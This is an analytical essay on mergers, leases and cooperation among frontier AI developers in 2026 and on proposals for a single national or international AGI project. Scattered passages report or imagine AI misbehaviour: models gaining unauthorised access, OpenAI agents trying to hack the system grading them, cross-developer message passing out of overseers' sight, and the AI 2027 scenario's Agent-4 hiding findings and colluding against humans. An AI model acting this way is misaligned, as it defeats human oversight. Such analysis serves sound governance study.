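In May 2026, three months after Musk called it "evil", Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI had built to train Grok. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* put the capacity at over 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips.

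SpaceX had more chips than Grok's customers needed, while Anthropic had too few to serve its own. In *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026), an analyst estimated that Grok brought in less than $1 billion a year while Anthropic was on course for more than $40 billion. SpaceX was still pursuing frontier models, and Musk said it had already moved its training to a larger site, Colossus 2, according to Willison's *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026).

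SpaceX's prospectus for its stock market listing, quoted in Willison (2026), gives the price as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at both sites, or nearly $45 billion in total. Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Musk then described it as a 180-day lease that either side could cancel with 90 days' notice afterwards. In posts quoted in The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, he said the short term was SpaceX's idea because "we might need it back at some point". The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* points out that the prospectus does not mention a six-month lease. By December 2026 the difference hardly matters, since on either account Anthropic can count on only 90 days' notice.

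Anthropic would survive losing Colossus 1, but losing it at short notice would hurt much more now than in a few years. Anthropic has agreements for up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon and another 5 from Google and Broadcom, and Colossus 1 is about 3% as large as those two combined. But the Google capacity will only start to arrive in 2027, and Amazon was due to supply less than 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026.

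Musk also wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to take back the computing power if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Roytburg found no such term in the press release and could not tell whether it was in the contract. If the condition is enforceable, a direct competitor of Anthropic would presumably decide what counts as harm, and would gain from finding some. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of unauthorised access by its models, and the partnership was still running a month later. The incidents may have fallen well short of Musk's threshold, but he has not said publicly what it is.

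### SpaceX buys Cursor

Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers use AI models from several developers, so its maker, Anysphere, was a customer of OpenAI and Anthropic. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed a deal under which it could either buy the company for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for their joint work. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) described the deal as an effort to catch up in AI coding tools. SpaceX exercised the option on 16 June, days after its shares began trading, and paid entirely in stock. Lazarus (2026) calculated in *SpaceX' surging stock paid for the $60 billion Cursor acquisition* that a few hours' rise in the share price had covered the cost.

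The purchase closed on 14 August, after regulators approved it. SpaceX gained what it called "distribution to expert software engineers" (WTOP, 2026). Cursor gained chips, and it says SpaceX's computing power will let it build stronger models that are cheaper to run (The Next Web, *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*).

The two companies did not need common ownership to work together. They had released Grok 4.5 in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*), and Grok 4.6 followed two days before the deal closed. The purchase makes the partnership harder to end, and Cursor can no longer take its customers and engineers to a different developer.

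### OpenAI withdraws its models, then restores them

A change-of-control clause lets one party to a contract leave if the other gets a new owner. OpenAI's agreement with Cursor had such a clause, and on 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it would use it. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed 12 November as the agreement's last day and ruled out supplying new models before then. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would obey its terms of service. It pointed out that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk took over, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The violation involved distillation, or training one model on another's outputs.

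OpenAI also gave a reason more related to safety. Its next model, Astra, would be more capable, and OpenAI said this made the company more accountable for how others used the model. Earlier in August, OpenAI had announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest cybersecurity risk level in its safety policy.

Within hours, Anthropic said it would provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to Euronext. By contrast, Anthropic cut off the coding tool Windsurf in 2025 when OpenAI was trying to buy it, according to State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026). The article suggests two reasons for the change: Claude was the most heavily used family of models in Cursor, and Anthropic was renting chips from Cursor's new owner. Anthropic did not explain its decision, but either reason would have made leaving expensive.

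OpenAI did not cut off access in November, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Its models, including Astra, would stay in Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. OpenAI said that technical progress by both companies had made the agreement possible, and that it strengthened protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). Outsiders cannot tell how strong the new protections are. The threat to leave may have won real concessions, or OpenAI may simply have wanted the customers back.

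The clause worked better than OpenAI's charter promise in one respect. A change of ownership is easy to verify and the contract set a deadline, so OpenAI acted within two weeks. OpenAI also had little to lose by acting, whereas it would lose nearly everything if it stopped competing with a rival. Cursor's chief executive said that OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of the tool's traffic, and programmers could have kept using them by paying OpenAI directly.

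### Why buying a customer or supplier can speed up a race

A purchase like Cursor can bring a trailing developer closer to the front. Gan's contest model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose two developers are level and a third is a year behind. With Gan's figures, the chance of losing the prize means that a month's delay reduces each leader's expected stake by about 2.4%, and the third developer's by about 2.1%. If an acquisition brings the third developer level, the loss is 2.5% for all three. The leaders hardly react because they were already racing each other. With a single leader and one rival a year behind, a rival that caught up would raise the leader's loss from about 1.5% to 2.25%, giving it a much stronger reason to hurry. OpenAI and Anthropic are close together, so strengthening SpaceX probably affects SpaceX's own behaviour most.

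Acquiring customers could also make a developer more careful. If Cursor doubled the business that SpaceX would keep after losing the race, SpaceX would lose about 1.7% of its stake from a month's delay instead of 2.5%, and it would have more to lose in a catastrophe. But programmers can change tools easily. If they leave for whichever company has the best model, SpaceX would have to win the race to keep Cursor's business, which gives it another reason to go fast.

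Losing access to another developer's model can push a customer to build its own. In January 2026, according to State of AI, Anthropic discovered xAI's engineers using Claude through Cursor and blocked them. An xAI co-founder told staff that they would lose some productivity and speed up work on their own coding models. A developer that fears being cut off in the same way has a reason to buy its suppliers before a rival does, and each purchase gives the remaining developers more reason to fear losing access.

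The lease of Colossus 1 had a more direct effect because it put to use computing capacity that Grok could not fill. Anthropic said it would use the chips to serve subscribers, but that frees more of its other chips for research. The warning from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about extra resources in a crowded market applies here. The rent might make SpaceX less hostile to Anthropic's success, but it is a fixed sum, so SpaceX earns no more from it if Anthropic reaches AGI first.

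### Earlier deals that joined research groups

In 2014, Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, for a reported £400 million. Google already had an AI research group, Google Brain, so the purchase put two of the world's strongest groups under one owner. As a condition of the sale, Google promised DeepMind's founders an ethics board, but it never disclosed the board's members. DeepMind later sought a more independent legal structure, and The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had refused.

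The purchase also helped create a new competitor. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if somebody was going to develop advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI that December. Economic models with a fixed number of developers leave out the possibility that one company's consolidation gives others a reason to enter.

DeepMind and Brain stayed separate inside Google until April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google, now facing a strong outside competitor, then merged them under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, said the merger would significantly accelerate the company's progress in AI, and Google also presented it as a way to develop AI more safely. The merged group released its first Gemini models that December.

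In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Inflection, and most of the company's staff. Inflection was a start-up that had been training models close to the frontier. Microsoft reportedly paid it about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its technology. Britain's competition authority decided that hiring a team in this way could count as a merger, but cleared the deal because Inflection had been a weak competitor. Inflection turned to selling AI tools to businesses. Suleyman's group at Microsoft later began training large models of its own, so Inflection's departure may not have reduced the number of developers for long.

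| Deal | Change in frontier developers | Change in compute under one command | Safety condition | Competition review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google buys DeepMind, 2014 | One fewer, until OpenAI's founding in 2015 | DeepMind gains Google's machines | Ethics board | No known in-depth review |
| DeepMind and Google Brain merge, 2023 | None, as Google owned both | One manager for both groups' research | None announced | None needed for an internal merger |
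| Microsoft hires Inflection's staff, 2024 | One fewer, until Microsoft trained its own large models | Small, as Microsoft already had far more | None announced | Cleared in Britain |
| SpaceX and xAI merge, 2026 | None | None, as Musk ran both | None announced | No known review |
| Anthropic rents Colossus 1, 2026 | None | Over 220,000 chips pass to Anthropic's use, but SpaceX can take them back | Musk's "harm humanity" remark, perhaps not binding | Not a merger |
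| SpaceX buys Cursor, 2026 | None | Cursor gains SpaceX's chips | None announced at purchase; OpenAI later added terms of use | Approved |

### What the deals did to each kind of takeover risk

The buyers wanted better products, more customers and more capital. None of them designed a deal as a safety measure, and nobody compared the companies' safety work before and after the deals. AI was also advancing quickly, so even a clear change in a company's caution would be hard to attribute to an acquisition. We can tell from the record who gained chips or customers, but not whether a deal made a misaligned system more likely.

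A trailing developer that catches up has roughly the opposite effect on the risk of single-system takeover to a merger. Suppose SpaceX's systems had been too weak to take control or to stop another system, and the deals made them as strong as those of two leaders. By the first toy calculation, the deals would raise the overall risk unless rivals were more than 90% likely to be able to stop a bad system. SpaceX has not yet caught up, so the actual change in 2026 was probably much smaller.

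Because SpaceX controls the chips, it might be able to stop one of Anthropic's systems by cutting power to Colossus at once, even if the contract requires notice. But copies of Claude also run on machines belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so switching off one site would not stop a system that had spread. The ability to cut power would be useful in an emergency only if all the major suppliers acted together, on evidence they had agreed in advance to accept.

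OpenAI could use its change-of-control clause without asking SpaceX. DeepMind's ethics board was a weaker safeguard because Google controlled both the board and the company it was meant to oversee. A developer that wants a safety condition to last after a sale should give the right to enforce that condition to someone the buyer does not control.

The Cursor purchase affects the risk of takeover by many systems differently, because Claude, GPT and Grok models now work in a tool that SpaceX owns, sometimes perhaps on the same code. One developer's model could find faults that another's had introduced. The models could also pass work or messages to one another without Anthropic or OpenAI seeing the whole exchange, the kind of gap that the experiment with Claude and Llama exposed. SpaceX is best placed to watch for this, but it would be monitoring its competitors' models along with its own.

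None of the acquisitions eased the competition that could gradually push people out of decision-making. The businesses that use these coding tools still have to keep up with one another, and SpaceX paid $60 billion largely to sell them more automation.

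## Proposals for one government-led AI project

The acquisitions of 2026 left the number of frontier developers unchanged, and no developer has stood down for a rival. A government could force developers to combine. Some proposals would put all American frontier development into one project, and others would share such a project among allied countries.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, compares having one project with having several. Forethought is a research group that studies how the world might manage the arrival of very advanced AI. In the note, "centralising" means merging all the Western projects or closing all but the leading one. The question is mostly about the United States because the leading Western developers are American.

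### Racing in the West and racing with China

A single project would have no Western competitor, so racing within the West should decrease, though Hadshar and Davidson think it might not decrease much. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation might have limited racing between separate companies anyway. Competition can also make companies more careful, since they examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, for example, but a monopoly would have no rival to do this.

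The argument about China depends on the size of the American lead. Hadshar and Davidson think the best time to slow down is when AI is about as capable as people but not yet far beyond them, because that is when it first threatens human survival and when safety work is especially valuable. A country with a long lead can stop there for months without losing first place. Pooling every American developer's chips might get the country to that stage sooner and let it stay there longer. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates that a leading company acting alone might have two to nine months to spend on safety, while the US government might secure one to three years.

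But China could respond by centralising too. Suppose separate American companies would reach the dangerous stage in 24 months and a Chinese project in 30, giving the US a six-month lead. If pooling makes the Americans 25% faster, they reach it in 19.2 months and their lead grows to 10.8 months. If China then centralises and also becomes 25% faster, it reaches that stage in 24 months and the lead shrinks to 4.8 months, less than before either side centralised. China would need to speed up by only 19% to bring the lead back to six months.

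Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that China would speed up, but they acknowledge that they could be wrong, since it may not have enough chips to go much faster. They note that China may be quicker at centralising than the United States. It might also blockade Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips.

Even a longer lead might not be used for a pause, because a president who had merged the country's AI companies to beat China would find it hard to explain why the winning project should stop for six months.

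It is also unclear whether one project would be faster than several. Some critics of centralising expect it to slow progress drastically, and cite nuclear fusion, in which many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s until one expensive reactor design took most of the public money. That example is disputable, because fusion may have slowed for lack of better magnets and materials. The Manhattan Project, which people often cite in favour of centralising, is also a poor precedent, because hardly anyone in the West had been working on a bomb before it began.

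A better reason to expect a slowdown is that an AI project's speed depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run and how to fix failed training runs. The best-run of several competing companies will probably make these decisions better than one organisation under political control. Without a close rival, a slower project would be good for safety. But in the example above, a 20% loss of speed would delay the Americans by six months, from 24 to 30, and use up their entire lead before they reached the stage where they wanted to pause.

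### Theft of model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards or monitoring. If China stole them, the American lead would shrink, leaving less time for a pause. A criminal group might use a stolen model to make weapons.

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could draw on the government's own expertise. Suppose three companies have equally good models, and a thief has an independent 30% chance of stealing the weights from each. The chance that at least one theft succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A single project would be safer even if a concentrated attack on it were twice as likely to succeed as an attack on any one company, since its risk would then be 60%.

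The comparison overstates the single project's advantage in some ways. A government could provide or require strong security at several companies, which would lower the 30%. A national project would also be a more tempting target, and attacks might begin before its defences were ready. It could even be easier to penetrate if it had more staff and buildings than the companies combined. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising is more likely to keep weights away from weaker thieves than from China, which could mount a serious attack and would have more reason to.

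### Who would hold the power

Their main worry is that people could use the project to seize control of the country. A company with competitors has to sell its best models or lose customers to someone who will. A monopoly could keep its best models to itself, so everybody else would fall further behind. It would also work closely with the government, so the two would no longer be separate centres of power. A small group could train the models to be secretly loyal to it, and fewer outside experts would be able to expose this.

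The government could require the project to let many companies adapt and sell its models and to open its risk assessments to scrutiny, and could forbid it to lobby. But a government could reverse these policies, whereas a company with competitors has to sell its models to survive. Hadshar and Davidson have seen no convincing answer to what would stop the project from ignoring the checks on it once it was powerful enough.

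Their best guess is that centralising is probably bad on balance, because it would concentrate power. They hold this view loosely, but are firmer that nobody should be very confident centralising would be good. They think it matters more whether a project is well designed than whether there is one project or several.

The conclusion also depends on how likely an AI takeover is, because if a misaligned system takes control, it no longer matters much which humans were in charge of it. The authors put the risk of doom from misalignment below 10%, a lower estimate than many others in the field give.

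Suppose centralising would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth but raise the risk of a permanent human dictatorship, if no takeover happens, from 5% to 10%. Suppose also that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the takeover risk starts at 10%, centralising raises the combined risk from 14.5% to 17.2%. If it starts at 50%, centralising lowers the combined risk from 52.5% to 46%. Centralising lowers the combined risk only when the takeover risk starts above about 22%. With these made-up figures, two people who agreed about the effects of centralising could still disagree about whether to do it, because they had different estimates of the initial takeover risk.

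### Whether every extra project is another gamble

A common objection to this analysis is that it treats rival projects mainly as a cause of racing. Even if nobody hurried, each additional project would be another chance to produce a misaligned system. On this view, the correct policy is to build as few systems as possible, inspect each one carefully, and use the aligned ones for safety research that makes later systems more likely to be aligned.

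The objection relies on the first assumption in the toy calculation at the start, that one misaligned system does more harm than an aligned one can prevent. The argument for this assumption is that attacking is easier than defending. People die easily, a pandemic is easier to start than to stop, and a system that can make credible threats may need to coerce only a few officials. An aligned system that arrives three months before a misaligned one might not be able to do much in that time, except prevent others from building their own. That would also centralise AI development, but later and more hurriedly.

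The reply is that one good project can also make the others safer. It might find a reliable method of alignment and share it, or show experimentally that ordinary training produces systems that seek power, which would make every developer more careful. If five projects each had an independent 40% chance of finding such a method, the chance that at least one would succeed is 92%, compared with 40% for a single project. The others would still have to adopt the method, and companies are reluctant to share valuable methods with competitors. But customers have a selfish reason to want AI that does what they ask, so a developer that could prove its system was aligned would put pressure on the rest to do the same.

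Both sides may be right at different times. Today's systems are weak enough that people can usually recover from a bad one, so several projects trying different approaches seem worth the extra risk. Once a single system could design a weapon that nobody could survive, another project would be much harder to justify. Even a lone project risks producing a dangerous system every time it trains a stronger model, so closing its rivals reduces the risk little if it trains new generations as fast as they would have.

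If a single American project built a misaligned system and did not notice, no other Western developer would have a comparable system to detect or resist it. Outside evaluators might still find the fault, but only if the project gave them access. China's best system might be strong enough to intervene, though it could be misaligned too.

Centralising would end the danger of American developers' systems fighting or colluding with one another. It would not end the military rivalry between the United States and China, and could make it worse. It also would not stop copies of the project's own AI from coordinating, as OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face.

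### A project confined to pre-training

One compromise is to centralise only pre-training, the stage of development that makes models much more capable. In this first and most expensive stage, a model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. A single project would only pre-train models and test them for catastrophic risks. At least five private companies would then fine-tune the models, build products and sell access. Hadshar and Davidson mention a design like this as a way to limit a central project's power.

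Western companies could no longer race to pre-train the largest model, and customers would still have a choice of suppliers. The project could not charge consumers monopoly prices or spend its profits on politics. But it would get each new model first and would probably need AI agents of its own for research and testing, so the people inside would have the country's strongest systems for some time before anyone else. The plan's weak point is that a law might not be able to limit their use of these systems to testing.

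Five sellers would give little protection against a fault in the base model. If the project missed a hidden goal, all five companies could build it into their products, and their systems might fail together. Because the companies' models would share a base, faults could spread from one company's models to another's, as in the experiment by Cloud and colleagues. Each company could also introduce new faults by fine-tuning the model after the project had finished testing it.

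The companies' systems would still compete on behalf of their customers, so the gradual loss of human influence that Critch and Kulveit describe would continue. Because the systems would share a common origin, they might be less likely to fight each other and more likely to collude.

### Pooled computing power in *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and others wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario forecast that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. It has two endings, one in which the leading company keeps racing and one in which it slows down. In the slowdown ending, the government consolidates American developers in the middle of a crisis.

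The fictional leader, OpenBrain, has an AI called Agent-4 that speeds up its research 70-fold and may be misaligned. A committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, and brings in several dozen outside researchers, which multiplies its alignment expertise by five. They question isolated copies, which contradict one another, and learn that Agent-4 has been hiding discoveries about how AI systems work internally so that it can make the next system loyal to Agent-4. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

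The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in readable English. It is weaker and speeds up research only 20-fold, so OpenBrain's lead over the fictional Chinese developer, DeepCent, begins to disappear. The president then uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to close the next five American companies' projects and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%.

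By December 2027 the two countries' systems are about equally capable, but OpenBrain has five times as much computing power as DeepCent. By February OpenBrain's newest model speeds up research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for DeepCent's. The pooled chips therefore allow OpenBrain to give up its lead to work on safety and then regain it. Catching Agent-4 happened earlier and depended on the vote and the outside researchers, not on the pooled chips.

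Success depends on the step from Safer-1 to Safer-2. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but researchers can see this in its written reasoning. Over about two months, they train many versions, read each one's reasoning, and change the training until the model has the right goals. If the new training had taught the models to write innocent reasoning while keeping their old goals, the researchers would have seen the same encouraging results. More chips would have let them make more attempts, but would not have helped them tell which ones had really worked.

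In the scenario, Safer-3 designs the superintelligent Safer-4, and other AIs do most of the work on its safety tests. If Safer-4 were misaligned, nobody would know until it was too late. By then OpenBrain would have half the world's AI chips and no American rival.

DeepCent's system would be the only one left to stop it, but a rival's system may be able to detect that another is misaligned and still not help. In the other ending, DeepCent's system works out that the American one is misaligned, but because it is also misaligned, it makes a deal with the American system against the humans.

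Consolidation in the United States also fails to prevent an arms race. In both endings, the two countries build huge robot economies and new weapons until their AIs negotiate a treaty and jointly design a successor to enforce it. In the slowdown ending, the treaty brings peace because Safer-4 is aligned and reports the talks accurately to the White House. In the other ending, both AIs are misaligned, the treaty is a secret bargain between them, and their successor kills nearly everyone.

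The happy ending does not solve the problem of human power either. A committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials controls the AI, and some of them fantasise about taking over the world. Each member can read every other member's conversations with the AI, which is meant to make secret plotting harder. The takeover of the five companies is also smoother than it might be in reality, because their leaders accept token payments and do not sue.

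The AI Futures Project does not recommend this route. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. It favours "multiple companies across multiple countries" moving slowly, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

### An international project modelled on Intelsat

A project shared by several countries would be harder for one president to capture. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a monopoly on developing AGI that no single country could turn into a dictatorship. The monopoly would let the project slow down at dangerous moments, and the member countries would restrain one another.

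Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) takes as its model the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States could have built such a network alone, but in 1964 it invited its allies to join. It started with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that it would always have more than half. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes, so the United States had to win over at least some European members. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days, which was the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan, so Europe could delay those decisions but not block them forever. Intelsat covered every inhabited continent by 1969.

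MacAskill's version would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are included because advanced chips depend on their industries. China could join later. The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as otherwise. This would bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill accepts in exchange for more control over the pace afterwards, when AI systems could do much of the safety work.

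The central idea of the plan in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is to give the other participating countries real influence over a few decisions and leave daily operations to the United States. This makes the plan easier for Washington to accept and less likely to be slowed by bureaucracy.

The project would have to persuade outside countries not to race or attack it. Those that agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap access to the project's AI, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade with members. The arrangement should reduce conflict among the members' systems and perhaps with countries that accept the offer. But China might refuse, and a country facing permanent exclusion might decide sabotage was its best option.

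#### Limits on only the most dangerous capabilities

A monopoly on all frontier AI would also stop outsiders from building useful systems. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill suggests a narrower monopoly. Only the project could train models that were above a set size and also aimed at automating AI research, designing chips or producing things like engineered pathogens. Automated AI research matters most because it could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one within months. Other companies could still train large models for other purposes, and governments would subsidise AI that helps people forecast events, analyse policy or negotiate agreements.

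Only a handful of companies can afford such large training runs, so inspectors could test their models during training or work inside the companies. Deciding which models to forbid is difficult. A model that writes excellent software is already useful for AI research, and a customer might fine-tune a permitted model into a forbidden one. MacAskill compares the rule with the law on financial fraud, which works without an exact list of everything it prohibits. But courts usually deal with fraud after the damage is done, which would be too late for a system that had begun to improve itself.

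The narrower monopoly would be somewhat safer if the project's system were misaligned, because outside companies would still have strong models and skilled people who might notice the problem. But it would leave more systems that could fight or collude.

#### Why the arrangement should expire

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it. The project decides whose instructions its AGI follows, and by default it would follow those of the project's governing board. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the board could gain a decisive strategic advantage, and would then decide what happened to everyone else.

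Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* recommends a temporary arrangement because the founders would be designing a government in a hurry, before they understood the world it would rule. Under its draft treaty, members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Voting shares would stay fixed until then, because if votes followed population, a country might gain control by creating vast numbers of digital citizens.

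Intelsat did renegotiate. Its permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share of the vote at 40% and took management away from the American company that had run the network. But in 1973 the United States did not have a decisive strategic advantage over its partners. A country that controlled superintelligence could ignore the deadline, so the other members could rely on the promise to renegotiate only as far as they could enforce it.

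*AGI and World Government* prefers a project led by governments because companies have no experience of wielding political power legitimately. It also says a private company is the least likely candidate to become a world government, since its own government could step in and stop it. A coalition of the richest democracies would have no higher authority to stop it, so the features that make the project legitimate also make it harder to stop if its AI is misaligned.

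### Who could halt the project

Under MacAskill's rules, ordinary decisions need a simple majority, and the United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to make these decisions alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The draft treaty counts deploying a model as a major decision, but not starting or stopping a training run.

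| Action | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Start, continue or pause a training run | The United States alone can decide, within a safety policy that two thirds of the votes have approved |
| Deploy a model or release its weights | Two thirds of the votes and six founding members |
| Decrypt the stored weights | Six founding members |
| Switch off the data centres | Apparently any founding member |

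A misaligned system could do serious harm while the project was still training it or using it for research, before anyone voted on deploying it. At that stage, the other members could not outvote the United States to stop the work. They would have only the kill switches, which the leaders of every founding member could use. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept these and offers a milder version in which each country could destroy only its own share of the chips, so one worried ally could slow the project but not halt it.

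Without the rule that six founding members must agree, the United States might be able to pass every major decision alone. The rule appears in the summary of the design but not in the draft treaty, which requires only two thirds of the votes. Companies could buy up to 23% of the shares, without votes. If they bought the full 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 shares, or 67.5%, which would be enough to pass major decisions if only voting shares counted.

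The lock on the weights would use a method such as Shamir's Secret Sharing. The project would encode the decryption key as the point where a curve crosses the vertical axis, and give each founding member one other point on the curve. Any six points are enough to reconstruct the curve, while five are consistent with every possible key. This would prevent the United States from taking a stored copy and running it alone. It would give less protection once a model was in use, because the computers running it normally need the decrypted weights.

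All these controls work only if somebody realises something is wrong. If the project's system were misaligned and nobody noticed, the members would have no reason to use the switches, and they would have banned the outside projects most likely to discover the problem. The project would also have far larger training runs than anyone else, so this design could produce the widest gap of all between the strongest system and the next. A switch used late might also fail if the system had already copied itself to computers outside the project.

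In a purely American project, the final decision would probably belong to the president, as it does for nuclear weapons. But unlike a nuclear launch, a training run that is already under way continues without further orders. Requiring new permission at each stage would be safer, because doubt or deadlock would then lead to a pause. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), an analysis of a government-run American project, recommends regular reports and constant checks on whether the project is on track to control systems smarter than people. It also recommends keeping open the option of abandoning rapid development if the evidence suggests it can't be done safely.

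MacAskill has become less sure that an international project is a good idea. According to a footnote to the proposal, he now thinks a sudden explosion in AI capability is somewhat less likely, and that ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment. Forethought does not plan to pursue the work further, but published it in case a crisis makes governments want such a plan quickly.

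### American policy in 2026

The US government is not building a single AI project. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for evaluating frontier models and giving the government early access to them. The next day OpenAI published its own proposal for federal law. As the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes it, the proposal would turn several states' AI safety laws into national ones, override the states, and strengthen the federal centre that tests frontier models. The White House Accord, which six companies signed in September, also leaves those companies separate.

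The closest idea to consolidation is for the government to own part of the major AI companies. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, senior officials have discussed acquiring stakes in them, and Sam Altman has suggested that OpenAI could give the government shares voluntarily. Small stakes would not merge the companies, but a government that owned part of every developer would gain less from one of them beating another and, with enough votes, could press them all to slow down.

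Hadshar and Davidson disagree with people who expect rising training costs to lead to a single project whatever the government now intends. If the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, two projects can split the revenue equally and both still cover their costs. The government could also get most of what it wants for national security through contracts. To keep the leader from pulling too far ahead, they suggest that it could be required to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. That would limit how much more powerful one system could become than the others, but it would also put more copies of powerful models into more hands.

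## Agreements to slow down without merging

Developers can also slow a race without merging, by agreeing to limit how fast they build more capable models. In Gan's model, a limit that binds all three developers cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, while one developer slowing alone cuts it only to 57%. In September 2026 the leaders of four developers publicly favoured slowing down together, and six days later some of the developers' customers sued.

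### From acting alone to acting together

In the safety policy it published in 2023, Anthropic promised to hold back a more dangerous model until matching safeguards were ready, even if that meant slowing down by itself. It revised the policy in February 2026 and no longer promised to delay such work alone.

The Anthropic Institute, part of the company, later explained the problem with pausing alone in an essay on recursive self-improvement (an AI system designing its own successor). *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the Institute's view that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without giving the world a way to decide what should happen next. If the least cautious developers caught up, everyone might be less safe. The Institute expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.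 It wanted such a pause to include well-resourced developers in several countries, with terms setting out what would trigger it, what would end it and who would judge.

This is a good argument against relying on one developer's restraint, but it does not show that such restraint is useless, since a developer that pauses at least stops adding to the danger itself.

In July, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The statement did not commit any company to slow down.

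Dario Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was his alarm at the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents tried to hack the system that graded them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

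Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models show many of the relevant faults, so he thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. By pacing, he means that companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

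His plan has three steps:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier developer gives a team from an outside organisation, such as the evaluation group METR, ongoing access like an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps assess its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. *Democratic coordination.* Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
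3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, taking account of how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. The step is useful mainly because it would make a later limit easier to verify. Bank regulators similarly place supervisors inside some of the banks they oversee.

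Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, as Constantin reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also responded favourably. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Stan.

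### The White House Accord

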